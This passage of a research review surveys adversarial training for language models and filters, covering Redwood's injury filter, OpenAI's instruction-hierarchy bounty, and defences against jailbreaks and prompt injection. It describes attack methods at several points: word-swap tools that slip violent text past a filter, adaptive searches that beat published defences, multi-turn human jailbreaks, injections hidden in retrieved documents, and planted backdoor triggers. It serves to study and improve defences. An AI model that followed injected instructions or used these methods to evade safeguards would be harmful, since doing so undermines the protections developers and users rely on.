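Wallace and colleagues chose so few passages because a model can improve quickly on a small set. Twenty daily rounds might therefore imitate years of attack and retraining on a wider range of text. Within that small set, their result supports the view that retraining makes models safer. Training on the workers' attacks reduced errors on the experts' statements. The experts were not trying to fool the model and had not copied the workers' tricks, so the repairs must have covered more than the exact attacks.

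But every test statement was about a paragraph the model had already trained on, with roughly 700 examples per paragraph. Some of the gain may come from learning facts about those paragraphs, such as the size of Faraday's family, which wouldn't help with other text. To test this, the researchers gave the models two existing collections of sentence pairs on other subjects. All three trained models scored about the same as the starting model, which had not been trained on any of the new data. As far as these tests could detect, twenty rounds of retraining improved the model only on the ten paragraphs it had trained on.

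A chatbot's users can send it any text. Covering 10,000 passages as densely as Wallace and colleagues covered ten would take about 7 million checked statements, and 10,000 passages are still a tiny part of what people write. With enough variety, a model might learn general skills, as the researchers hoped, instead of facts about particular passages. Their experiment can't show whether that happens, because they never varied the number of passages.

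The model was also still failing on the ten paragraphs when the team stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy was levelling off. It was wrong more than twice as often as people were. The model was small by current standards, and a larger one would probably have come closer to human accuracy. Still, failures remained even though this was the longest series of human attacks and the task was unusually narrow.

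### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, set a stricter goal of building a system that never failed in one particular way. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a filter that rejects that sentence if it adds an injury. Anything as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, as did illness and death. A missed injury represented the kind of catastrophe that a future AI system must not cause even once.

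The team attacked the filter in three ways:

1. **By hand.** Contractors wrote violent passages from scratch while watching the filter's score, and submitted those that it rated as probably safe.
2. **By paraphrase.** GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrote the contractors' passages, and people checked the versions that got past the filter.
3. **With a tool.** Contractors edited violent passages on a screen that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements in order of how far each would lower the score.

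Ziegler and colleagues trained a new version of the filter after adding the examples from each attack, which gave them four versions including the original. The attacks supplied 18,910 examples in total. The researchers removed an ordinary example for each one they added, so every version trained on the same number of examples.

They then measured how long contractors took to break each version with the tool. Each day for two weeks, each contractor attacked one randomly chosen version without knowing which it was. Keeping the same version all day gave them time to learn its weaknesses. Contractors clocked in and out, and other people confirmed the breaks. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool.

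| | Original filter | Filter trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per break, with the tool | 13 (95% interval 12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes per break, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Injuries per 100,000 filtered sentences | 3.0 (0–7.0) | 2.2 (0–5.6) |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

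After retraining, attackers took about twice as long with the tool and 2.2 times as long without it (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). The filter rejected about as many harmless sentences as before, so it was not simply rejecting more of everything.

Ziegler and colleagues also took the attacks that beat each version of the filter and tried them on the other versions. The final filter caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions. The attacks that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of its failures had been there from the start. Retraining fixed some failures and created few that these attackers could find, but enough old ones remained for a contractor to find another every 26 minutes.

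The remaining breaks were somewhat milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten breaks of each version without knowing which version each had beaten, and the later versions' breaks scored lower on average. The worst break of the original filter revealed that a character had lost a hand. The worst break of the final filter showed a dead character meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies that he had died too. This is weak evidence because it rests on ten examples per version and one judge, and the team's own later attacks undermined it.

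### Twice the effort, the same ordinary failure rate

The original and final filters each missed two injuries in a set of about 100,000 ordinary sentences, 2,447 of which contained an injury. One intermediate version missed three. The original and final filters both missed a vague hint that a person in a dream was dead. The original also missed a sentence in which a character mentions someone who has died, which the final filter caught. The final filter missed a sentence that the original had caught, in which a man hears that he "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him. Of these three sentences, the researchers considered only the one about someone who has died to contain a clear injury.

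With so few misses, the test couldn't have detected even a large improvement. If retraining had halved the expected number of misses from two to one, the final filter would still have missed two or more injuries about a quarter of the time by chance. Redwood would have needed more than twenty times as many labeled sentences to detect a halving reliably. A second comparison gives better evidence that little changed. The filter rejected any sentence it judged to have more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, and this strict rule accounted for much of its reliability. When Ziegler and colleagues relaxed the rule, all the versions missed more injuries, but they still didn't differ meaningfully from one another.

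Attackers and ordinary users can run into different failures, so a repair can slow attackers down without reducing failures in ordinary use. Suppose the filter misses injuries described in strangely worded sentences, which only an attacker would write, and injuries that are vaguely hinted at, which also appear in ordinary stories. If attackers find both kinds equally often and retraining completely fixes only the first, attackers will take twice as long to find a failure, but the filter will miss just as many injuries in ordinary stories as before.

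| | Breaks per hour before | Breaks per hour after | Ordinary failures per million before | Ordinary failures per million after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangely worded sentences | 2.3 | 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Vague hints | 2.3 | 2.3 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 4.6 | 2.3 | 30 | 30 |

After retraining, an attacker needs 26 minutes per break instead of 13, but a reader of ordinary stories is no safer. If retraining had fixed the vague hints instead, the attacker's time would also have doubled, but ordinary failures would have almost disappeared. A developer therefore can't tell from minutes per break which of these has happened.

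Redwood's attackers wrote strange sentences. In one session, the starting text described a character who expected to search more than a hundred bodies in a building, and the filter gave it a 67% chance of containing an injury. After 23 minutes of word swaps, the score had fallen to 0.2% and the character was talking about "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that maze". A filter trained on thousands of passages like this could learn to flag mangled prose without getting better at recognising injuries.

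### Redwood's second look

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, written after the paper, suggests that much of the gain came from the filter recognising signs that a text was written as an attack. If so, the filter became more likely to reject text in the attackers' style, but perhaps no more reliable on other text. The team did not test this directly. Retraining also doubled the time contractors needed to fool the filter without the tool, so the filter can't have relied only on the odd words that the tool suggested. But its training data also included passages that people wrote by hand to fool it, and those may have recognisable patterns of their own.

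They also found that severe failures remained. One of the researchers used the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by garbled text about patrol boats and spying. The filter gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury and let it through. The search took about 40 minutes, longer than the contractors' average of 26, but the contractors were submitting examples with much milder injuries.

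The contractors' instructions help explain the difference. Redwood had told them to push the filter's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which rewarded borderline cases. They wrote sentences that only implied an injury, so the filter was trained on those and on few examples of the blatant failures that the project most wanted to prevent. Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies, and that the filter had probably improved little against some other kinds of attack.

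A follow-up check showed that the retrained filter had not learned to recognise the tool-written attacks as violent. Under an ordinary rule, which rejects a sentence only if the filter rates an injury as more likely than not, it would have passed more than 99% of the attacks held back from its training. People had labeled most attacks of this kind as injuries. Retraining had only slightly raised the probability of injury the filter assigned to them, which was enough for the very strict rule to reject some more of them.

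Redwood Research concluded that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. The team nevertheless declined to call the outcome a negative result for this kind of training, because they thought their own choices might explain it:

- **Borderline training examples.** They had not trained on the worst failures, so they were not surprised that those failures survived.
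- **Too few updates.** They updated the filter only once while contractors were attacking with the final tool. People could keep using a trick long after it had stopped teaching the filter anything new.
- **A small model.** It could not learn much from a few thousand attacks.
- **A task that is easy to fail by accident.** The filter could miss an injury simply because it misunderstood the story. The team would have preferred a task in which a system can cause harm only if it is capable enough to do so, and can avoid harm by not acting.

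These are fair reasons not to generalise from one flawed attempt, but they are guesses, since Redwood did not rerun the project with the changes. The experiment by Wallace and colleagues is relevant to the second reason, because they updated their model after every round. This produced better training data than attacking a frozen model did, but it still left many failures on ten paragraphs. More frequent updates would probably have improved Redwood's filter without coming close to eliminating its failures.

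The result was negative for the procedure Redwood used. Retraining with three kinds of attack and nearly 19,000 added examples doubled the effort contractors needed to find failures, but it did not detectably improve performance on ordinary stories, and a skilled person could still find blatant failures in under an hour.

### OpenAI's test with 127 attackers

Both of those experiments used small models from before 2023. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (March 2026) reported a similar comparison on a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. They trained it to give first priority to rules from the company that runs the system, then to those from the developer of an app, then to the user's requests, and finally to any text the model reads through its tools. For example, if the system's rules forbid revealing a PIN, the model should keep it secret however the user asks.

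The training attacks came from another language model with its safety training removed. For each task, this attacker wrote a message, tested whether it made the current version of GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revised it. GPT-5-Mini then trained on the final message and was rewarded for following the rule. A short program checked whether it had followed the rule, which avoided the disputes over labels that complicate judgements about injuries or insults. Because the attacker always worked against the latest version, its attacks became harder to resist as training went on.

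Guo and colleagues then hired 127 people across the United States to attack three systems: the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with an output monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the retrained model that read each reply and flagged any that broke a rule. If it flagged a reply, the attack failed. People could refine their attacks after seeing the results. Each assignment paired one system with one task, and everyone who succeeded at the same assignment split a bounty, usually $510. Each person earned more when fewer succeeded, which gave people a reason to persist with hard tasks and keep their tricks secret.

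| | Original model | Retrained model | Retrained model with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attacked | 271 | 265 | 268 |
| Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Average attempts per task | 33 | 52 | 43 |
| Total attempts per successful task | 91 | 448 | 608 |

The last row follows from the other three. Guo and colleagues also give success rates per attempt of 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%, which imply somewhat fewer attempts per success but a similar pattern. By either calculation, retraining multiplied the number of attempts per success by about four or five. The fall from 36.2% to 11.7% understates the improvement, because people tried harder against the retrained model and still succeeded less often.

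The monitor's effect is less clear. Attackers succeeded 31 times without it and 19 times with it, but the difference could be due to chance, and they made fewer attempts per task when it was present. In separate tests with stored attacks, safeguards of this kind tended to reduce the retrained model's general capability more than they improved its robustness.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared when they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. OpenAI's figures do well by that standard, since all three systems were tested with the same kinds of task, the same pay and the same automatic check. However, ten assignments for each of 127 people would make 1,270, and the results cover only 804, so some people may have given up or skipped tasks. The 804 were split almost equally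 among the three systems, which makes it less likely that the missing assignments favoured one of them. Guo and colleagues also don't report hiding from people which system they were attacking.

### How close the test was to the training

The people attacked the model on 19 types of task, trying, for example, to make it reveal a password, use a banned word or break a required format. All 19 types were in the training data, so the model had already practised guarding PINs against an automated attacker before people tried to get them. The test shows that retraining on machine-written attacks can help a model resist human ones, which Redwood's experience had given reason to doubt. It doesn't show how well the model would resist determined people on a task it had never practised.

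Some evidence covers other tasks, but it comes from stored attacks that could not adapt to the new model. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports results on longer conversations that people had written to break earlier models. When a user's request conflicted with the system's rules, the share of correct replies rose from 84% to 95%. When a developer's instructions conflicted with the system's rules, the share stayed at 86%. The training therefore carried over to one kind of conflict but not the other, even though both called for the same ranking of instructions.

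A persistent attacker could still find failures in the retrained model, even on the practised tasks. Guo and colleagues froze the model and trained another language model to attack it, rewarding the attacker for each broken rule. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose gradually during training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a later automated attacker from OpenAI that substantially outperformed human red-teamers on tasks it had not trained on. Paid volunteers achieved the 11.7% with about 52 attempts at each task, and attackers with more attempts or better tools would probably succeed more often.

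## Tests on attack styles absent from training

Developers can't collect every kind of attack in advance, so the value of retraining depends partly on transfer, meaning improvement on attacks unlike those in the training data. An attack may be a new example of a known style, such as another backhanded compliment. It may use a style absent from the training data, such as role-play when the model trained only on direct requests. Or it may reach the model through a new channel, such as a long conversation or a retrieved document when the model trained on single messages. Most evidence from repeated rounds, including the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, concerns new examples of known styles.

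### Questions written to fool a model

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran an experiment with 984 online workers, 741 of whom wrote questions about the opening 100 words of Wikipedia articles. The researchers randomly assigned each writer to fool the language model BERT, to fool another called ELECTRA, or to write questions without a model to fool. Writers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 passages, and other workers checked about a fifth of the questions.

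The researchers took all the questions that had fooled BERT, about 11,300. They built two comparison sets of the same size, with the same number of questions per passage. One was a random sample of everything the attackers wrote, whether or not it had fooled BERT, and the other came from the group that had no model to fool. They then added each set to the original training data of RoBERTa, which nobody had attacked in this experiment.

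The table compares the two attack collections with the ordinary questions. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, and the averages in the last column are calculated from the published scores for each dataset.

| Questions added to RoBERTa's training data | Three earlier adversarial sets | DROP | Average of 11 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled BERT | +9.1, +9.3, +6.2 | +3.1 | −6.3 |
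| Random sample of all attack questions | +8.5, +9.1, +7.2 | +6.3 | −1.3 |

In the three earlier sets, people in another project had written questions to fool RoBERTa, BERT and an older model. Training on questions that fooled BERT therefore helped against attacks by different people on different models, though in the same style. The other twelve datasets contain questions from many sources, such as trivia, news and textbooks. RoBERTa did worse on eleven of them after this training than after training on ordinary questions. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also required writers to fool a model.

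The results for other models were less favourable to the attack data. When BERT was trained on the new questions alone, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than attack questions on nine of the twelve datasets, by more than 10 points on six. Training ELECTRA on attack questions written against it helped no more than training it on ordinary questions, even on the earlier adversarial sets.

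Attackers may change the mix of questions, which could explain both the gains and the losses. In samples of about 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so attackers moved on to other subjects. A model trained on their questions sees more of what other attackers will ask and less of what most people ask.

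Suppose hard questions make up 80% of an adversarial test and 10% of an ordinary one. A model trained on ordinary questions gets 30% of the hard questions and 80% of the easy ones right. A model trained on attacks instead gets 45% of the hard questions and 75% of the easy ones right. Training on attacks therefore raises the score on the adversarial test from 40% to 51% and lowers the score on the ordinary test from 75% to 72%.

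On the adversarial sets, the random sample did about as well as the successful attacks, and it lost much less elsewhere. A developer who retrains only on successful attacks may therefore be discarding useful data. But Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and more rounds might have favoured the attack data, as they did in Wallace and colleagues' experiment.

### Getting more from old attacks

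In Adversarial NLI, training BERT on the first round of attacks barely improved its performance on the next two rounds. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, got a larger improvement from the same attacks by training a second language model, T5, to write similar ones. They chose a T5 model that was no better at the task than BERT, so that any gain would come from the attacks and not from a stronger model's knowledge.

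One version of the generator imitated the attacks directly. The other recombined phrases from them and used a small classifier to steer each new statement towards the intended label.

| BERT's training data | Accuracy on round 1 | Accuracy on round 2 | Accuracy on round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| With direct imitations | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| With steered imitations | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
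| With automatic word swaps | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| With direct imitations of ordinary examples | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |

Training on imitations of the round 1 attacks raised accuracy on both later rounds by at most about 11 points. Part of that gain only brought BERT up to the 33% expected from guessing, but the rest was still larger than the gain from the original round 1 attacks. Training on similar imitations of ordinary examples didn't help, so the benefit came from the human attacks and not just from extra text.

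Attacks that often fooled the model were not necessarily useful for training. The word swaps fooled the retrained BERT in 98% of the cases where their labels were correct, more often than either kind of imitation, but training on them lowered accuracy on the first two rounds. Label accuracy did not predict the benefit of training either. In samples of 100, the researchers agreed with the labels of 51% of the word swaps and 39% of the direct imitations.

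Sinha and colleagues then varied the number of human attacks available to the direct imitator, which always produced 10,000 new examples. With 1,024 attacks, BERT achieved about three-fifths of the gain it got with all 16,900, reaching 36.5% accuracy on round 2 and 36.1% on round 3. With 500, its accuracy on round 2 was lower than without imitations, and with 100 it did not improve on either round. These figures understate how many attacks a developer would need, because BERT itself had already trained on all 16,900 in every case.

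The gains were much smaller on hate speech. The researchers scored the filter on how reliably it ranked hateful text above harmless text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Steered imitations of round 2 raised the score on that round from 0.76 to 0.83. The scores on the next two rounds rose only from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, which is within the margin of error. Direct imitations didn't help with the later rounds.

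All the later attacks in these tests came from the original projects, with the same instructions and interface. Nobody attacked the improved models, so the tests can't show how quickly people would have found new failures in them.

### Holding out a whole style

A harder test is to train a model on some styles of attack and measure it on others. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used no realistic attacks in training. Ordinary adversarial training changes a model's input until the model fails, then trains it to give the right answer anyway. Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal activations instead. The idea is that many different inputs may cause a failure by disturbing the same internal features, so a developer could repair the failure without finding those inputs.

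Casper and colleagues tested models on photographs against 18 kinds of attack that they had kept out of training. They trained many versions to see how much accuracy on ordinary images each lost in exchange for robustness. Latent adversarial training improved robustness 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, measured by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs. Ordinary adversarial training against one style of attack left most versions more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.

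The latent method's advantage nearly disappeared on passages that people had written to fool Redwood's injury filter, where its improvement was only 1.1% greater than the ordinary method's. Casper and colleagues also planted hidden triggers in language models and tried to remove them without using examples of the triggers. The latent method did better on one dataset and the ordinary method on another, and some runs of each method made the triggers harder to remove. Their largest model had 7 billion weights, and they didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules.

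Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tested jailbreaks on the task of stopping a model from giving practical help with making a bomb. They trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 stored attacks covering many kinds of harm, with attacks making up 11%, 15% or 16% of the training data. They then measured how often four styles of attack produced dangerous instructions.

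| Model | Stored attacks | Attacks rewritten by a language model | A style found by hand | Automated search for odd strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 11% attack data | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| 15% attack data | 0% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 16% attack data | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Retraining looks completely successful against the first two styles. Wang and colleagues were not surprised, because the rewritten attacks closely resemble the stored ones. The style found by hand broke every retrained version, but less often than it broke the original. The percentages in that column are rough because the researchers graded only ten replies per model, so 10% means one dangerous reply. The version that resisted the automated search gave a borderline answer, and the researchers thought more tuning of the attack might have broken it.

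Some tests from late 2026 show almost complete transfer to unseen attack styles. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. The defence rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on three styles of harmful prompt, and 96.4% when trained only on undisguised harmful requests. It rejected 98.3% when trained only on human-written disguises and 97.2% when trained only on machine-optimised ones, so adding more styles brought no benefit.

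*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even better result for a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The researchers trained the detector on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each family. On average, it caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms. One likely reason is that all four families had the same goal, which the detector could learn from any of them.

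### When the attacker responds to the defence

A held-out attack style is new to the model, but nobody designed it to beat that model's defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

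Three of the 12 defences relied on training a model against attacks. Meta-SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks on AI agents, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful content. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks against this defence, and it succeeded 100% of the time. The same method also beat StruQ in every case tested.

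*The Attacker Moves Second* blames the rise from 2% to 96% on small, fixed collections of attacks, which a model can overfit. But the attacker also had many more chances, so overfitting can't be the only reason. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) distinguishes the advantage of having more attempts from that of learning from the replies. Most attackers who could make 100 independent attempts would get past a defence that stops 98% of attacks, even if none of their attacks were in a new style.

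People found failures that the automated search missed. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people took part, so this doesn't mean that a typical person was better than the search.

The paper accepts that adversarial training can work when the developer searches for strong attacks against the current model during training, as researchers do with images, but it expects protection only against the range of attacks the search covers. A year later, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), whose team includes creators of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, applied this approach to prompt injection in *SecPO*. For each training example, an automated attacker tries 240 injections against the model and keeps the strongest. The team also changed the training objective, which in Meta-SecAlign had kept the model close to its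 original, vulnerable behaviour.

They tested the result on a model with 27 billion weights, using the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* with 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The most successful of three adaptive attacks, none of which were used in training, succeeded on 13.3%, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The model performed about as well as before on nine tests of ordinary work.

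This is the best evidence that retraining can protect a language model against stronger attacks than it has seen. Training on the strong injections cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new objective cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6, so the improvement did not come only from adding more successful attacks to the training data. However, all three test attacks were automated, like the one used in training. Human attackers might have succeeded more often, as they did against the earlier defences.

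### The same attack through a new channel

In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) kept the text of each attack the same and changed only the channel it arrived through, to isolate the channel's effect. Small language models first answered a maths problem, then received text meant to make them change their answer. The text arrived as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a software tool's output or a message from another AI agent. An attack counted as successful only if the model had been right before it and was wrong afterwards.

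Models trained to resist attacks in follow-up messages gave in to 18% of attacks sent that way. When the same text appeared in a retrieved document, they gave in to 53%. Some of this difference existed before the training. The original model gave in to 70% of one kind of attack when it came as a casual follow-up, and to 92% to 96% through the other three channels. That model may have treated documents and tools as more authoritative than a chat message.

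Training on attacks in the same channel as the test worked much better. Attacks in documents succeeded 6.1% of the time against a model trained on them, down from 65.5%. Against another model, trained on attacks in both documents and tool outputs, the average success rate was 13.9% across all four channels, including the two left out of training. With a larger model, the average fell to 9.4%. Training in several channels gave some protection in others, but Mishra and colleagues tested only four channels and one type of task.

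In a more hopeful example, the *SecPO* model also resisted adaptive attacks hidden in images, although its developers had not set out to defend against them.

Long conversations are a more familiar way to attack a model, and Dinan and colleagues' repaired filter had already proved easier to fool in them than with single messages. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defended versions of Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, for the same weakness. Experienced attackers tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests. Each attacker could talk to the model for up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people might attempt the same one. The researchers compared the attackers' results with those of six automated single-message attacks, counting the automated attacks as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

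| Defence | Broken by automated attacks | Broken by people in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Training to refuse partway through a reply | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Commercial version of circuit breaking | 0% | 70.4% |

The zero comes from the developers' own tests, which may have used different settings. In the other rows, human attackers succeeded on 20 to 65 percentage points more of the requests than all the automated attacks combined. Automated attacks succeeded less often against the commercial version than against ordinary circuit breaking, but human attackers succeeded more often, so the automated results ranked these two defences in the wrong order.

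The comparison changes both the attacker and the channel, so people might have done better than the automated attacks even with a single message. But about 92% of their successes took more than one. The single-message successes amount to roughly 6% of requests per defence, in line with the automated attacks on the two most resistant models. That is only suggestive, since nobody asked the attackers to succeed in one message. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose defences that hadn't been trained against any particular attack. Their results show that tests in one channel can badly overstate safety in another, but they don't show how much better these models would have done after training on conversations.

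### Surface features or a missing ability

A retrained model may still fail against new attack styles for two plausible reasons. It may have learned surface features of the training attacks, such as their wording or position, without learning what makes them harmful, in which case training on more varied attacks should help. Or the new style may require an ability the model did not practise in training, such as recognising a purpose that becomes clear only over several messages. More varied attacks may then do little until the developer gives the model more information or starts from a more capable one.

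*TRACER* gives the clearest evidence that models learn surface features of attacks. A model that resists a piece of text in a chat message but follows it in a document must be able to detect the attack. Its training must have taught it partly to distrust follow-up messages, which Mishra and colleagues call "channel-specific skepticism". Redwood's injury filter had a similar weakness, since it learned to give tool-written attacks slightly higher scores without classifying most of them as violent.

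The results for *AttentionSwitch* support the same conclusion. Training on plain harmful requests protected a model against disguised ones, so the model could almost certainly already recognise the harm beneath the disguise. In cases like this, retraining only has to teach the model to use that ability when deciding whether to refuse, and it may then also work against attack styles that nobody has collected.

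Dinan and colleagues' filter saw only the latest message, so it couldn't have recognised insults that depended on context. Wang and colleagues tested five filters against the attack style found by hand, which most chatbots didn't treat as dangerous. To block every dangerous reply the researchers had found, a filter built on GPT-4o would have had to refuse only 0.24% of ordinary requests. The other four, built on weaker models, would have had to refuse between 6% and 96%. Wang and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o filter's better result to its stronger underlying model.

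Greater ability did not make the GPT-4o filter safer in general. Another style of attack planted instructions for the filter in the text it was checking. To block those attacks, the GPT-4o filter would have had to refuse every ordinary request, while the other filters would have had to refuse between 31% and 65%. A more capable model can understand more attacks, but it can also follow more of the instructions they contain.

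Multi-turn jailbreaks could succeed because models have limited ability or because they rely on surface features. Modern chatbots can read the whole conversation, so they have the information that Dinan and colleagues' filter lacked, but Li and colleagues note that developers often train refusals on short, single-turn exchanges. An experiment could separate the two causes by training models of different sizes on harmful requests made in a single message, then testing them on the same requests spread over several messages. If larger models resisted the longer versions without further training, limited ability would be the more likely cause. If models of every size failed until they were trained on a few of these conversations, reliance on surface features would be the better explanation.

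## Side effects of retraining on found failures

A repair can make the model fail on inputs it used to handle correctly. Software engineers call these new failures regressions. They are failure migration in the strict sense, because the repair creates them rather than leaving old failures for attackers to find.

A total test score hides the new failures that retraining causes. If retraining fixes 80 failures on a test and causes 60 new ones, the developer sees only that there are 20 fewer failures. To detect the new ones, the developer has to run both versions of the model on the same inputs and count how many failures were fixed and how many were introduced.

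### One misleading cue for another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, made composite photographs of cars and trained models to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched it in 95%. A model could therefore score well by using the background or the object instead of the car.

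The researchers then tried a training method that gives extra weight to the groups of images the model handles worst, which resembles retraining on failures that people have found. The method needs labels for the cues it is meant to correct. The accuracies below are calculated from the published results.

| Cues labeled in training | Usual mix of images | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
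|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Correcting for the background more than halved the errors it caused and more than doubled those caused by the object. Correcting for the object did the reverse. On the usual mix of images, accuracy fell by less than two points either way, so a developer who watched only that figure would hardly notice. Three other methods showed the same pattern. (Li and colleagues trained separate models with and without each correction, and did not repair a finished one.)

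*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple linear model, in which each cue adds a fixed number of points for or against the right answer. The model is right when the total is above zero. Suppose the car's shape is worth 3 points, the background 2 and the object 4, and retraining teaches the model to ignore the background.

| Image | Total before the repair | Total after the repair |
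|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleads | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Only the background misleads | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Only the object misleads | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Both mislead | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

The model used to get the third kind of image right only because the background helped outweigh the object. If the images came in the same proportions as in Li and colleagues' training set, this repair would raise the failure rate from 0.25% to 5%.

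The lowest total still improves, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, correcting for more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst combination, even when it lowers accuracy on others. Li and colleagues' results fit this, since every method that corrected for a single cue did better on images where both cues mislead. The order of repairs also matters. If the developer in the example had removed the object's influence first, every image would have been classified correctly, because the shape's 3 votes outweigh the background's 2.

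In Alavi's simulations, accuracy moved in the predicted direction in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons. But when only half of the training examples had the cue scrambled, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Developers usually mix found failures with older data, so they may see a weaker effect.

The trade-off between cues can also be avoided. Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each cue, plus a classifier that set each layer's weight. Accuracy stayed above 90% whichever cues were misleading, but they had to know the cues in advance.

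Casper and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training made most of their image models better at resisting one attack but worse at resisting another. There is less evidence of this tradeoff in language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls adversarial training "imperfect" because attackers keep developing new attacks that work, but those attacks could exploit weaknesses that existed before the training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it a "standard but flawed defense" and also reports that developers' work on robustness has made safeguards much harder to get around.

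Retraining can also teach a model to use a new misleading cue, as Redwood suspected when its filter seemed to pick up signs of the attackers' style. In *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) deliberately created such a case. They trained a model to judge whether product reviews were positive, using a small sample in which every review that mentioned battery life was positive and every review that mentioned skin was negative. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.6% on reviews with the same bias, but fell from 82.6% to 80.7% on the full range of battery and skin reviews, a drop that could be due to chance. Testing only on reviews like those in the training sample would have made the repair look successful.

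### Repairs that spread too far

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) repaired language models one behaviour at a time. Their tool uses GPT-3 to generate test sentences, a person keeps the valid ones that the model being repaired gets wrong, and that model trains on them. The person then searches the same area again for failures.

The second search often found failures that the first repair had caused. Some models treated neutral statements such as "I am a racial minority" as negative. After the researchers trained a model on examples like this, it often rated strong opinions about immigration as neutral too, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". It had apparently learned that the topic is neutral, but the researchers meant to teach it that stating one's identity isn't a complaint. A company team had the same problem with a tool that finds tasks in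 emails. After they taught it that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, it began to wrongly flag "the event will be attended by the dean".

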